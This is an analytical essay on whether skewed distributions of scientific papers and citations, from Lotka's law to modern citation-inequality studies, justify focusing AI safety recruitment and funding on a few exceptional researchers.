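# Heavy-tailed research output and what it implies for AI safety talent

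## From skewed research output to a claim about AI safety talent

In most sciences, a small share of researchers accounts for a disproportionate share of published work and citations. In 1926, Alfred Lotka described how the number of authors with n papers falls roughly in proportion to 1/n², a pattern later named Lotka's law. *How much does performance differ between people?*, an informal literature review by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, estimates that among scientists with long careers, the most-cited 1% receive about 7% of all citations and the most prolific 1% write about 4% of all papers.

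Some people who work on AI safety conclude from this pattern that their field's progress depends on a few individuals, and that recruiters and funders should look for those individuals rather than try to enlarge the field in general. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said, for instance, that he now aims his outreach at the very best people. The conclusion may be right, but inferring it from a skewed distribution of papers requires several further claims, each of which could be false.

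### AI safety as a field

In this argument, AI safety means work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Alignment is the part of that work that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. For example, training a model not to deceive its users is alignment work, while testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is safety work outside alignment.

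Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, such as work on bias and privacy. They also observe that people in the field often talk and act as though it was only about catastrophic risks from future systems. This matters for claims about talent because, as Daniel and Todd point out, the top 1%'s share of output depends on whom one counts. A handful of researchers will account for a much larger share if one counts only people working on catastrophic risk than if one also counts everyone who studies algorithmic bias.

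AI safety research is varied. Some researchers write conceptual arguments about harms that no system has yet caused. Others study existing systems by measuring what a model can do, attacking it as a malicious user would (red-teaming), or tracing the computations inside it (interpretability). Still others try to change how developers build and train models. One example is scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise systems that know more than they do. In one such technique, called debate, a system defends its answer against challenges from a second system, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have checked the answer alone judges which system won. It is not obvious how to rank a philosopher, a builder of tests and a training engineer on one scale.

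*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in the 2000s that machines more capable than people could cause human extinction. Dario Amodei and colleagues turned such worries into a technical programme in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its five problems included scalable oversight and reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing the intended task. As a technical discipline, AI safety is about ten years old. Much of its early support came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Daniel and Todd wrote their review with that movement's recruitment and hiring in mind.

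These origins explain why the field's output takes unusual forms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists web forums, prize competitions and research papers among the ways the field develops and spreads its ideas. A result may therefore appear as a journal article, a preprint, a long forum post or software such as a test suite. Some of what safety researchers at AI companies learn never leaves the company. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, recommends that future reviews cover preprints, technical reports and forum posts.

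Many people in AI safety also call their field preparadigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who argued that a mature science rests on a paradigm, a set of solved problems that its members accept as models of good work and use to judge new solutions. A preparadigmatic field lacks one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, its competing schools differ in their procedures, theories and even metaphysics, and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton, when several schools had different theories of what light was. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* calls AI safety preparadigmatic because its researchers don't share a description of the alignment problem. Some of them doubt that the field will ever settle on one.

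### The argument in five premises

Ex post describes output after the fact, and ex ante describes what someone could have predicted beforehand. A chemist's Nobel Prize is an ex post fact, while the chance of winning one that a well-informed hiring committee would have given her at 25 is an ex ante estimate. A person's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person. If a rival group would have made the same discovery six months later, the discoverer's counterfactual contribution is that the discovery came six months sooner.

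Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A small share of researchers produces a large share of measured research output.
2. Measured output, such as papers and citations, tracks what researchers really contribute.
3. The concentration comes from lasting differences between people, and others can recognise those differences in advance.
4. Nobody else would soon have supplied what the top people supplied.
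5. All of this holds in AI safety.

Conclusion: people who hire, fund and train AI safety researchers should put their effort into finding and backing a few exceptional individuals.

Evidence for the later premises is harder to collect. A citation database is enough to check how skewed the counts are, but nobody can rerun a science without its best people. Premise 1 also describes output only after the fact, whereas a recruiter has to decide in advance.

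*How much do people differ in productivity?*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours' summary of the review, advises employers to invest heavily in advertising and selection where output is both skewed and partly predictable. Careful selection is less useful where output is more even or harder to predict. The summary also suggests that someone who moves from the 80th to the 90th or 95th percentile of a field, by choosing work that fits them better, could expect to produce several times as much.

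### How the argument can break

Citations can be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values make up a large part of the total, even if scientific ability is not. 80,000 Hours gives the example of everyone who needs a reference for some method citing whichever paper already has the most citations. A paper that came out slightly earlier than its rivals, or was slightly better, would end up with nearly all the citations. A similar concern came up over one of Daniel and Todd's opening examples, that among successful bestseller authors the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times longer than the median author. In the discussion of *How much does performance differ between people?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter guessed that such an author is nowhere near 25 times as talented, and that author and marketing team together are a little better in a winner-take-most market.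 Daniel answered that popularity and quality are hard to separate, since sales depend partly on how good a book is, and scientific prizes partly on how well known the work is. Both points can be true, and the argument depends on how much of the gap in citations would remain if someone could measure the work directly, which may differ between fields.

Even if the counts are accurate, large differences in output could come from luck rather than ability. A list of lottery payouts accurately records what each player won, and a few players win almost everything, but none of them is more skilled than the rest. Studying past winners would therefore not help a funder predict the next one. Parts of science could work the same way. If twenty equally able laboratories each tested compounds at random and one found a useful drug, its contribution would be real and large, but it would be no more likely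 than the others to find the next one.

A defender of the argument will reply that science is no lottery, because measurable traits do go along with later success. They do, but a trait can predict success without predicting the extremes. Daniel and Todd make the point with a small model. Let a researcher's output Y be the product of two independent factors: X, which a recruiter can measure, and X′, which nobody can. The recruiter's best forecast, given X, is

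E[Y | X] = X · E[X′].

The average of the unmeasurable factor, E[X′], is the same for everyone, so the distribution of forecasts has exactly the same shape as that of X, however widely X′ varies. Suppose X is ability, normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and X′ is luck with a very heavy tail. A few people will end up producing a huge share of the total. But a person at the threshold of the top 1% in ability scores about 135, so a recruiter should expect them to produce 35% more than average. Ability does predict output in this example, but selecting the ablest person gains much less than the skewed record suggests.

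The model can also produce heavy-tailed forecasts if output is the product of many factors and a recruiter can measure a good number of them, because a product of many varying factors is usually heavy-tailed. Daniel and Todd think this is usually the case for complex work such as research, though they say their guess rests more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed, and that the review made them slightly less confident in it. Premise 3 therefore depends on how much of what drives extreme output is visible early on, which a correlation between a test and later success doesn't show.

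Even if the best researchers really are better and funders can recognise them, they may still be replaceable. Suppose two groups work on the same series of problems, and one always gets there three months sooner. Its leader has an outstanding record and any funder could have picked her out in advance, but without her each result would have come only three months later. A commenter in the forum discussion argued that the second-best scientist's work is probably not much worse than the best one's, and that the best one will end up using it anyway. The commenter asked whether a funder should be ready to pay 1,000 more for the best person's work if that person gets 1,000 more citations, and answered "Not obviously". Citations indicate how much better someone is than the typical researcher, while a funder needs to know how much better they are than whoever would otherwise do the work. That difference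 could be tiny in a crowded field, and very large where nobody else is looking at the problem.

Even if all four earlier premises hold in some mature science, they may not carry over to AI safety. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, predict later publications, so a recruiter in mathematics has a standard to select by. In a field whose schools disagree about what the problem is, a recruiter will tend to pick the people who do best by one school's standards, and that may turn out to be the wrong school. But Kuhn's account also gives the argument some support. He thought that a preparadigmatic period ends when one school solves shared problems so impressively that members of the other schools join it. If AI safety matures this way, the people who make the breakthrough could matter more than any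 individual does in a settled science, and be harder to spot beforehand. Moving from mature sciences to AI safety could thus weaken premise 3 and strengthen premise 4.

The premises can each be partly true, and someone who doubts them need not reject the conclusion altogether. A person who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, should give all five together only about one chance in three. But Daniel and Todd argue that uncertainty should push a decision-maker part of the way towards acting as if talent were heavy-tailed. For example, a funder who thinks it equally likely that the people she would pick as the top 1% will produce 20% or 4% of the field's output should expect 12% from them. That is three times the lower figure, which justifies a good deal of searching.

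The value of searching for talent depends on how precisely the searcher can identify the best candidates. As commenters in the forum discussion also pointed out, someone who wants the top 1% but can only narrow the field to the top 10% gains far less from the search. With 100 candidates, she must either back all ten who remain or pick one and accept a one-in-ten chance of having chosen the right person.

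## Lotka's law and the measurement of heavy tails

The evidence for premise 1 begins with Lotka, who used the 1907 to 1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a periodical that summarises chemistry papers, to count the entries for every author whose name began with A or B. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) describes his method. He credited each joint paper only to its senior author, which left him with 6,891 chemists and 22,934 papers, an average of 3.3 papers each. Of these chemists, 3,991 (58%) had a single paper, while Emil Abderhalden, a Swiss biochemist, had 346, or 1.5% of the total. Lotka noted that such a record was not really one person's work, since the senior author received credit for the co-authors' work as well.

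He then did the same with Felix Auerbach's tables of the history of physics up to 1900. Auerbach listed only outstanding contributions, so Lotka hoped this second count would reflect quality as well as volume. It covered 1,325 physicists and 3,398 contributions, and nobody had more than 48.

Lotka plotted the percentage of authors, y, against the number of papers they had written, n, with both axes logarithmic. A relation of the form y = C/n^α then becomes a straight line with slope −α, because log y = log C − α log n. He fitted the line by least squares, leaving out chemists with more than 30 papers and physicists with more than 17 because there were so few of them that the percentages fluctuated. The exponent was 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists, and he rounded both to 2. The people he left out had written 17% of the chemistry papers and 13% of the physics contributions.

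### The formula and its ceiling

Lotka's law in its general form is

f(n) = C / n^α, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

where f(n) is the fraction of authors who have exactly n papers. The constant C makes the fractions add up to 1, so its value follows from α. When α = 2, C is about 0.61. That means 61% of authors have one paper, a quarter as many (15%) have two, and a ninth as many (7%) have three.

If α = 2 in a field and nobody writes more than 100 papers, authors with ten or more papers make up only 5.8% of authors but write about 45% of the papers. The number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², and each of them writes n papers, so their combined output is proportional to 1/n. The sum of 1/n is 5.19 for n from 1 to 100 and 2.36 for n from 10 to 100, or about 45% of the full sum.

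The example needs a ceiling on papers per author because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the formula would otherwise give the average author infinitely many papers. Real careers end, so some ceiling always exists. Raising it from 100 papers to 1,000 increases the proportion of authors with ten or more papers only from 5.8% to 6.3%, but increases their share of the output from 45% to 62%. The top authors' share therefore depends on the few most prolific people, whom Lotka had excluded before he fitted his line.

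With α = 2 and the maximum set at Abderhalden's 346 papers, Lotka's law predicts that authors with more than 30 papers wrote 38% of the papers in the index. By Lotka's own totals, they wrote 17%. The law fits the large majority of chemists, who wrote only a few papers, well, but it greatly overstates the output of the most prolific ones.

### Price's square-root law

In the 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of the papers in a field come from a number of people equal to the square root of its total number of authors. Under Price's law, 10 people would write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 people would do so in a field of 10,000, so the share of people producing half the work would fall from 10% to 1% as the field grew. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (Mingers and Leydesdorff, 2015) describes Price as one of the first people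 to study networks of papers and authors, work that led him to the idea of cumulative advantage.

Price's law doesn't follow from Lotka's. In the example with a ceiling of 100 papers, half of the output comes from authors with eight or more papers, who make up 7.5% of authors whatever the size of the field. The two laws agree only when the field has about 180 authors, unless the ceiling rises as the field grows.

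Lotka's chemists also contradict Price's law, under which 83 of them (the square root of 6,891) would have written half the papers. The chemists with more than 30 papers each wrote 3,818 in total. Even if the top 83 had written all of those and another 30 papers each, they would have reached only 6,308, or 28% of all the chemists' papers. A similar calculation for the physicists gives at most about a third. The square-root rule therefore overstates how concentrated output is, at least in the two literatures Lotka counted.

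### Power law or lognormal

Lotka's law is a power law. The distinguishing property of a power law is that the frequency falls by the same factor every time n doubles, whether from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. With α = 2 that factor is four. The main rival description is the lognormal. A quantity x is lognormal if ln x follows a normal distribution with some mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives x the density

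p(x) = 1/(xσ√(2π)) · exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²).

Daniel and Todd suspect that many independent factors multiply together in research. The product of many such factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, because its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution.

On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a parabola that bends downwards, but the bend can be slight. Every tenfold increase in the number of papers makes the lognormal's slope steeper by 2.3/σ², so with σ = 3 the slope changes by only about 0.26 from 10 papers to 100. The curves separate clearly only in the far tail, where a sample contains few people, so a few more or fewer very prolific authors can change which curve seems to fit.

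Lotka's method made the problem worse. Milojević (2010), in *Power-law Distributions in Information Science*, simulated data from an exact power law with an exponent of 2, applied least squares to the raw points on logarithmic axes, and got an estimate of 1.31. Least squares gives every point equal weight, but most points lie in the tail and represent only one or two authors each, while others represent thousands. When she used maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed counts most probable, she got 2.01.

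She also examined real data on 294,456 people who published nanotechnology papers from 2000 to 2004. Averaging the counts within ranges of equal logarithmic width smoothed out the noise in the tail, leaving a line that curved slightly throughout. A parabola, which corresponds to a lognormal, fitted much better than a straight line. But a curve that flattens out at low counts and turns into a power law at high ones also fitted reasonably well, so the parabola's fit didn't establish that the distribution was lognormal.

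In an influential 2009 paper, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman called the straight-line method unreliable and set out a stricter procedure, which includes testing the power law against other long-tailed distributions. Bensman and Smolinsky judge Lotka's work by that standard and fault him for discarding the tail. In *Discrete Power Law with Exponential Cutoff and Lotka's Law*, Smolinsky (2015) fitted a power law to all 6,891 chemists, including those Lotka had cut off. His maximum-likelihood exponent was 1.97, very close to Lotka's round number of 2. He then compared the plain power law with one that has an exponential cutoff, a factor that shrinks exponentially as the number of papers grows. For Lotka's chemists that factor is about 0.84 at ten papers and 0.18 at 100, so it has little effect on most of the distribution but thins out the top.

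The version with the cutoff fitted significantly better. The test statistic comparing the two was 117.8, and anything above 6.64 is significant at the 1% level. Smolinsky warns that with thousands of data points even small differences between curves become significant, but here the difference is large where it matters (the 38% and 17% above). He didn't test a lognormal, so his result is evidence against the plain power law but doesn't establish what should replace it.

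### The dispute over job performance

A similar argument took place about job performance in general, which personnel psychologists had long assumed follows a normal distribution. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, challenged this assumption with 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, they took the five journals with the highest impact factors in each of 54 fields and counted the papers that each of 490,185 authors had published there between January 2000 and June 2009. They then fitted a normal curve and a power law to each field to see which fit better.

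The power law fit the data far better than a normal distribution in all 54 fields. In agriculture, for example, a normal distribution would put about 35 of the 25,006 researchers more than three standard deviations above the mean, which meant ten or more papers, but 460 researchers published that many. O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that individual performance follows a power law.

O'Boyle and Aguinis's finding that research output is nowhere near normally distributed is hard to dispute. But it doesn't follow that output obeys a power law, a point Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017) made in their reply, *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* Comparing two curves shows only which is closer to the data, and both may be wrong. A lognormal could also have beaten the normal curve by a huge margin, and O'Boyle and Aguinis hadn't tried one.

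Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, suspected that the extreme skew came partly from the measures used, and listed seven criteria a measure should meet before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about how performance is distributed. A count of papers in top journals, for example, leaves out everyone who tried to publish there and failed. When they counted the publications of untenured industrial psychologists in departments with research-oriented doctoral programmes, a normal distribution described them adequately. Such departments tend to dismiss people who publish little, and those who remain are more alike than the authors in a journal index. However, selective sampling can't account for 460 agricultural researchers with ten or more papers, so the heavy tail in the wider population is probably real.

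The agricultural data give another test of Price's law, which predicts that the 158 most prolific of the 25,006 authors (the square root) would account for about half of the roughly 48,000 authorships. Authors averaged 1.91 papers with a standard deviation of 2.54, and with a spread that small the top 158 can't have had more than about 13%. Whole careers could be more concentrated, since counts over a decade in five journals miss much of what a person writes, but 13% is far below half.

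Aguinis later reached a different answer. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, by Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, compared seven distributions on 229 samples, which included the same 54 research fields. The plain power law best described only five samples, and the lognormal 13. A power law with an exponential cutoff best described 113, and a simple exponential, which has a thinner tail, best described 58.

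Joo and colleagues classified 34 of the 54 research fields as following a power law with a cutoff, nine a lognormal, three a plain power law and one an exponential, and left seven undecided. But the statistical tests alone settled only 13 fields, nine of them as lognormal, including mathematics, statistics and genetics. For the rest, they used rules that favour simpler explanations. One rule treats the lognormal as too flexible and rejects it whenever the tests can't separate it from a power law with a cutoff. On simulated data with known distributions, the full set of rules picked the right one 91% of the time, compared with 58% without this rule. Still, for most sciences the data give little evidence on whether the tail is lognormal or a power law with a cutoff, and a plain power law is rarely the best fit.

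The shape of the distribution might matter for premise 3 if it showed how differences in output arise, but it is weak evidence of that because different processes can produce almost the same curve. Joo and colleagues interpret a cutoff as a sign that people produce at different steady rates, with diminishing returns for the fastest, and a plain power law as a sign of rare, unpredictable jumps. If they are right, a researcher's early rate would be a useful guide to later output in most fields. Smolinsky thinks Lotka's pattern more likely comes from mixing people whose careers differ in length and pace.

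### How the exponent varies between fields

The exponent still conveniently summarizes how quickly the number of authors falls as the number of papers rises, and it varies a good deal. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina, 2019) estimates it for artificial intelligence and collects earlier results for other literatures. The table compares some of these estimates with Lotka's two. Its last two columns are calculated from the formula, assuming no limit on the number of papers per author.

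| Literature | Exponent α | Authors with one paper | Authors with ten or more, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, 1907–1916 | 1.89 | 57% | 86 |
| Physics, up to 1900 | 2.02 | 62% | 60 |
| Dentistry | 2.49 | 74% | 17 |
| Artificial intelligence, 2008–2017 | 2.84 | 81% | 7 |
| Computer science (1979 estimate) | 3.0 | 83% | 5 |
| Information science | 3.5 | 89% | 1 |
| Library science | 4.0 | 92% | 0.4 |

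A higher exponent means a thinner tail, so prolific authors are rarer and produce a smaller share of the total. Four times as many authors have five papers as have ten when α = 2, and about seven times as many when α = 2.84. Milojević points out that the familiar rule that 20% of people produce 80% of the results holds only when the exponent is 2.16. At 2.84, the top 20% would produce about 48%.

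For the AI estimate, Ahmad and colleagues searched the Web of Science database for papers on artificial intelligence and tabulated 23,460 authors. They state in their abstract that Lotka's inverse-square law holds, but their own test contradicts it. An exponent of 2 implies that 61% of authors have one paper, and 81% of theirs did. The exponent of 2.84 fits well for authors with few papers. The highest class in their table is ten papers, with 65 authors. Only 26 authors have nine papers, so the top class probably includes everyone with more than ten as well. If so, just under 3 authors per 1,000 have ten or more papers, while an exponent of 2.84 predicts 7. The AI literature, like Lotka's chemistry data, therefore seems to have fewer very prolific authors than a plain power law predicts.

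We can't conclude from these numbers that AI research depends less on its most prolific members than chemistry did a century ago. Some of the difference comes from how the studies count authors. Lotka credited only senior authors, while the AI papers have 3.3 authors on average, and counting all of them brings in many people who helped once and never appeared again. How much of the literature a study covers also matters. One study of computer science found an exponent of 3, while another the same year argued that the inverse-square law held if the data came from a large collection of journals. A narrow search will find one paper by someone who has written 15 others elsewhere and count that person as a one-paper author. The AI data also stop in 2017, before the field's recent growth brought in many newcomers, so the exponent for today's literature could be quite different.

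### The top share

A funder mostly wants to know how much of the total output comes from the most productive people, and neither the exponent nor the name of the distribution is enough to tell them. Joo and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people whose output follows a power law with a cutoff and an exponent of 1.5. The top 10% account for anywhere from 30% to 92% of the output, depending on where the cutoff takes effect. Anyone can calculate the top share, meaning the fraction of all output that the top 1% or 10% produce, from the data without first choosing a distribution.

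If the data do happen to be lognormal, the top share depends only on σ. The top 1% produce

Φ(σ − 2.33),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. To see why, note that the top 1% begin where ln x is 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, at μ + 2.33σ. To add up output instead of people, weight each person by x. For a lognormal, this weighting shifts the bell curve of ln x to the right by σ² and leaves its width unchanged. The threshold, which lay 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the old curve, is only 2.33 − σ standard deviations above the centre of the new one, and the part of the new curve beyond it is Φ(σ − 2.33).

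With σ = 0, everybody produces the same amount, so the top 1% produce 1% of the total. They produce about 9% with σ = 1, about 20% with σ = 1.5, and about 37% with σ = 2. A person at the threshold of the top 1% produces about ten times as much as the median person when σ = 1, and about 100 times as much when σ = 2. Daniel and Todd's figures for scientists with long careers, 4% of papers and 7% of citations, would correspond to a σ of about 0.6 and 0.85 respectively. Tails this heavy matter to an employer, but they are far from heavy enough for a few people to produce nearly everything.

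The two literatures with counts by author support the same conclusion. The table by Ahmad and colleagues implies that the most prolific 1% of AI authors had at least 6% of the authorships, and probably not much more. A calculation like the one for Price's law shows that the top 1% of Lotka's chemists (69 people) wrote at most about 26% of the papers. Their true share is probably much lower.

The top share also has weaknesses. It is sensitive to the largest values. In the example with α = 2, the top 1% write 19% of the papers if the ceiling is 100, and 38% if it is 1,000. The top share also depends on whom one counts, as Daniel and Todd point out. With the ceiling at 100, if we leave out everyone with a single paper, the top 1% of the remaining researchers write 12% of the remaining papers instead of 19%. In a small field the top share is unstable, because the top 1% of 200 researchers is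 two people, and the figure could halve if one of them took a job elsewhere.

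## Whether publication and citation counts measure contribution

Premise 2 is that paper and citation counts track what researchers contribute. Citation counts matter more here, because a minor note and a major discovery each add one to a paper count.

### How concentrated citations are

Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, linked about 26 million papers published from 2000 to 2015 to just over 4 million authors in 118 disciplines in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. The most-cited 1% of authors had 14% of all citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, rose from 0.65 to 0.70. With a Gini of 0.70, the citation totals of two randomly chosen scientists differ on average by 1.4 times the mean.

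The 21% is three times Daniel and Todd's figure for scientists with long careers. Much of the gap probably arises because a sample of long careers leaves out the many people who write a few papers and then stop. If citations were lognormal, 21% would correspond to a σ of about 1.5, and Daniel and Todd's figure to 0.85.

Shares can be higher still within a single discipline. Kladakis, Mongeon and Bloch (2024), in *Citation Elites in Polytheistic and Umbrella Disciplines*, ranked physicists, economists and biologists at British and Danish universities by citations per year. The top 5% of British physicists accounted for 63% of the citations and 42% of the publications, and the top 1% for about 17% of the citations. But over half of that top 5% worked in particle physics, compared with under 2% of the other physicists. Particle physicists publish in very large teams, and Kladakis and colleagues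 credited every author with the whole paper. In economics, where teams are small, the top 5% of British economists accounted for only 14% of the publications.

Whether concentration is rising depends on whether it is measured across people or papers. Lariviere, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007*, found that citations had become more evenly spread across papers. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, attributed most of the recent decline in concentration to an arithmetic effect. If 1,000 papers receive 500 citations, at least half the papers must go uncited. As the number of citations grows, more papers get at least one, and inequality appears to fall even if researchers choose what to cite exactly as before.

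Kim and colleagues simulated a literature in which each paper in the top 1% was always 64 times as likely to receive a given citation as a paper in the bottom 70%. When they ran the simulation with the real yearly totals of papers and citations, the Gini coefficient fell even though that ratio stayed fixed. When they corrected the real data by resampling each year's papers and citations to match a base year, concentration across papers was largely stable from 1996 to 2014.

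So citations have become more concentrated among scientists without becoming noticeably more concentrated among papers. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different mixes of fields, but both results would make sense if top scientists' names were appearing on more papers. Nielsen and Andersen found that the top 1% increased their co-authored output more than other scientists did. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) summarises their results as showing no rise in the impact of each paper by the top 1%. Andersen says in Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* that the data don't reveal the cause. He suggests that citations bring grants and contacts, which bring more citations.

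### Papers and people

Citations are about as skewed across papers as across people. *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* reports that the top 25% of an institution's papers typically receive about 75% of its citations, with a Gini coefficient of 0.67. The skew is milder within a single journal. *Science deserves to be judged by its contents, not by its wrapping* found that the less-cited half of the articles in the journals it examined received roughly 20% of the citations.

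The skew also appears within one person's work. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) used Google Scholar to study world-leading scientists. On average, the top 1% of a scientist's articles (three articles out of 300) received 30% of that scientist's citations, the top 10% received 71%, and the bottom half received 2.7%. Frahm and Shepelyansky found a similar pattern across the scientists at a leading university, where the top 10% received about 65% of the citations and the bottom half received 3%.

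If scientists were interchangeable and only luck decided which papers did well, citations would be much less concentrated among scientists than among papers, because luck averages out over a career. Suppose every scientist writes 50 papers, and each paper's citations are a random draw from the same lognormal distribution with σ = 1.5. The top 1% of papers would receive about 20% of all citations, but the top 1% of scientists only about 3%. Nielsen and Andersen's figure for scientists is 21%, so scientists must differ in something that lasts from one paper to the next. That could be ability, but it could also be how many papers they write, how large their teams are, how many people work on their subject, or how famous their laboratory is.

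### What a citation count picks up

Some evidence that high citation counts correspond to real contributions comes from economics. Bensman, Daugherty and colleagues (2014), in *Power-Law Distributions, the h-Index, and Google Scholar (GS) Citations*, looked up the citations of five Nobel laureates in economics, then of a second sample of laureates as a check. Each laureate had a few works with far more citations than the rest, and these were on the subjects for which the laureate had won the prize. Citation counts therefore matched the prize committee's judgment of which of a laureate's works mattered most. But the study covered only laureates, so it doesn't show how many economists with equally high counts had contributed much less.

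Citation counts also depend on how many people write about a subject. Researchers from many fields turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic, and *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite* (Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues, 2022) found that 98 of the 100 most-cited papers published in 2020 and 2021 were about it. Much of that work was valuable, but a paper of the same quality on a rare disease had far fewer potential readers. Someone who solves an important problem that few others work on will look unproductive next to someone who makes a small advance in a crowded field.

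A researcher's citation count can depend as much on the database as on the work. Mingers and Leydesdorff found that one of them had 1,684 citations when counting only journals in the Web of Science, and 13,063 in Google Scholar. Google Scholar's records contain more errors, but much of the difference comes from books, reports and working papers that the Web of Science leaves out. The undercount is worse for anyone who publishes mostly outside journals, as many AI safety researchers do.

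### The Ortega hypothesis

Even if citations accurately measured each paper's value, that would not show that highly cited researchers could have succeeded without everyone else. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science has advanced largely through the work of astonishingly mediocre people. The Ortega hypothesis, named after him, holds that major breakthroughs depend on many modest contributions. The opposing view is called the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

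In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the Ortega hypothesis, which holds that science is built on modest work, by looking at whom physicists cite. They found that even physicists of little influence relied disproportionately on the work of a small elite. They concluded that science would lose little if funders supported only excellent research.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They took about 868,000 papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences, and the 9.8 million references in those papers to work published since 1996. They sorted the citing and cited papers into classes by how many citations each had received within five years, with the most-cited 1% as the top class. Under the Ortega hypothesis, highly cited and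 middling papers should cite middling work equally often. Under the Newton hypothesis, highly cited papers should cite other highly cited papers more often than middling papers do. They also considered the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, under which progress is largely a matter of chance and there should be no pattern.

In all four fields, the top 1% of papers cited other top papers more often than less successful papers did, as the Newton hypothesis predicts. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences, and smaller still in the social sciences, where the database covered only 3% of the references. Bornmann and colleagues worried that authors might just be citing papers that were already famous, so they repeated the test on references from 2003 papers to 2002 papers, whose eventual citation counts nobody could yet know. The results hardly changed.

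The second test rules out authors choosing what to cite by citation count, but not authors favouring famous names and journals, since a paper's authors and journal are known from the day it appears. It also doesn't rule out an effect of subject. Papers in a fast-growing area cite one another and all collect many citations, so top papers will cite top papers even if they depend on one another no more than papers in a quiet area do. COVID-19 research, for example, would have easily passed the Newton test for this reason.

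The test also looks at papers, although the Ortega hypothesis is about people. Even leading scientists get few citations for most of their papers, as Frahm and Shepelyansky's figures show. So some of the middling papers that Bornmann and colleagues counted were by eminent people, and some of the top papers were by people who never had another success.

In the life and health sciences, the top 1% of papers received more than 20% of all references, but most references still went to the rest. Suppose a paper on a new drug cites eight famous papers and 22 obscure ones. One of the 22 might report a method for purifying a protein without which the experiment would have failed, or all 22 might be cited out of politeness. The reference list wouldn't show which was true. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that a notable share of the work cited by top papers had only medium impact, and that nobody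 knows whether the authors could have done without it.

As Bornmann and colleagues note, reference lists also leave out technicians, equipment and money. They leave out failed searches too. In the earlier example of twenty laboratories testing compounds, later papers would cite only the laboratory that found the drug, but a funder who had supported just one laboratory would probably have missed the drug. These omissions all lead citation studies to underestimate how much the rest of science contributes.

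Citations are therefore fairly good evidence that researchers at every level rely heavily on a small body of work, but much weaker evidence that science could do without the rest. A funder who took Cole and Cole's conclusion literally would be relying on the second claim.

### Credit in teams

Counting gets harder when a paper has several authors. Full counting gives each author credit for the whole paper and all its citations. Fractional counting divides the credit equally among them. Lotka gave all the credit to the senior author.

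Full and fractional counting can give very different results. A 2012 paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson had 2,932 authors and had been cited over 4,000 times when Mingers and Leydesdorff wrote their review. Full counting credits each author with all 4,000 citations, adding nearly 12 million to physicists' combined totals, while fractional counting credits each author with about 1.4.

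The rule can also decide who ranks first. In an invented example, Ana has six papers with ten authors and 100 citations each, and she is never the senior author. Ben has written two papers alone, with 75 citations each. Chen runs a laboratory and is the senior author of four papers with four authors and 80 citations each.

| Researcher | Full counting | Fractional counting | Senior author only |
|---|---|---|---|
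| Ana | 6 × 100 = **600** | 6 × 100 / 10 = 60 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 × 75 = 150 | 2 × 75 / 1 = **150** | **150** |
| Chen | 4 × 80 = 320 | 4 × 80 / 4 = 80 | 4 × 80 = **320** |

Ana comes first under full counting, Ben under fractional counting and Chen if only senior authors count. None of the rules measures what each person did. If Ana had the ideas and did half of the work on each of her papers, her fair share would be 300 citations, which is twice Ben's total and five times what fractional counting gives her. If she only ran a routine test for each paper, even 60 might be too many.

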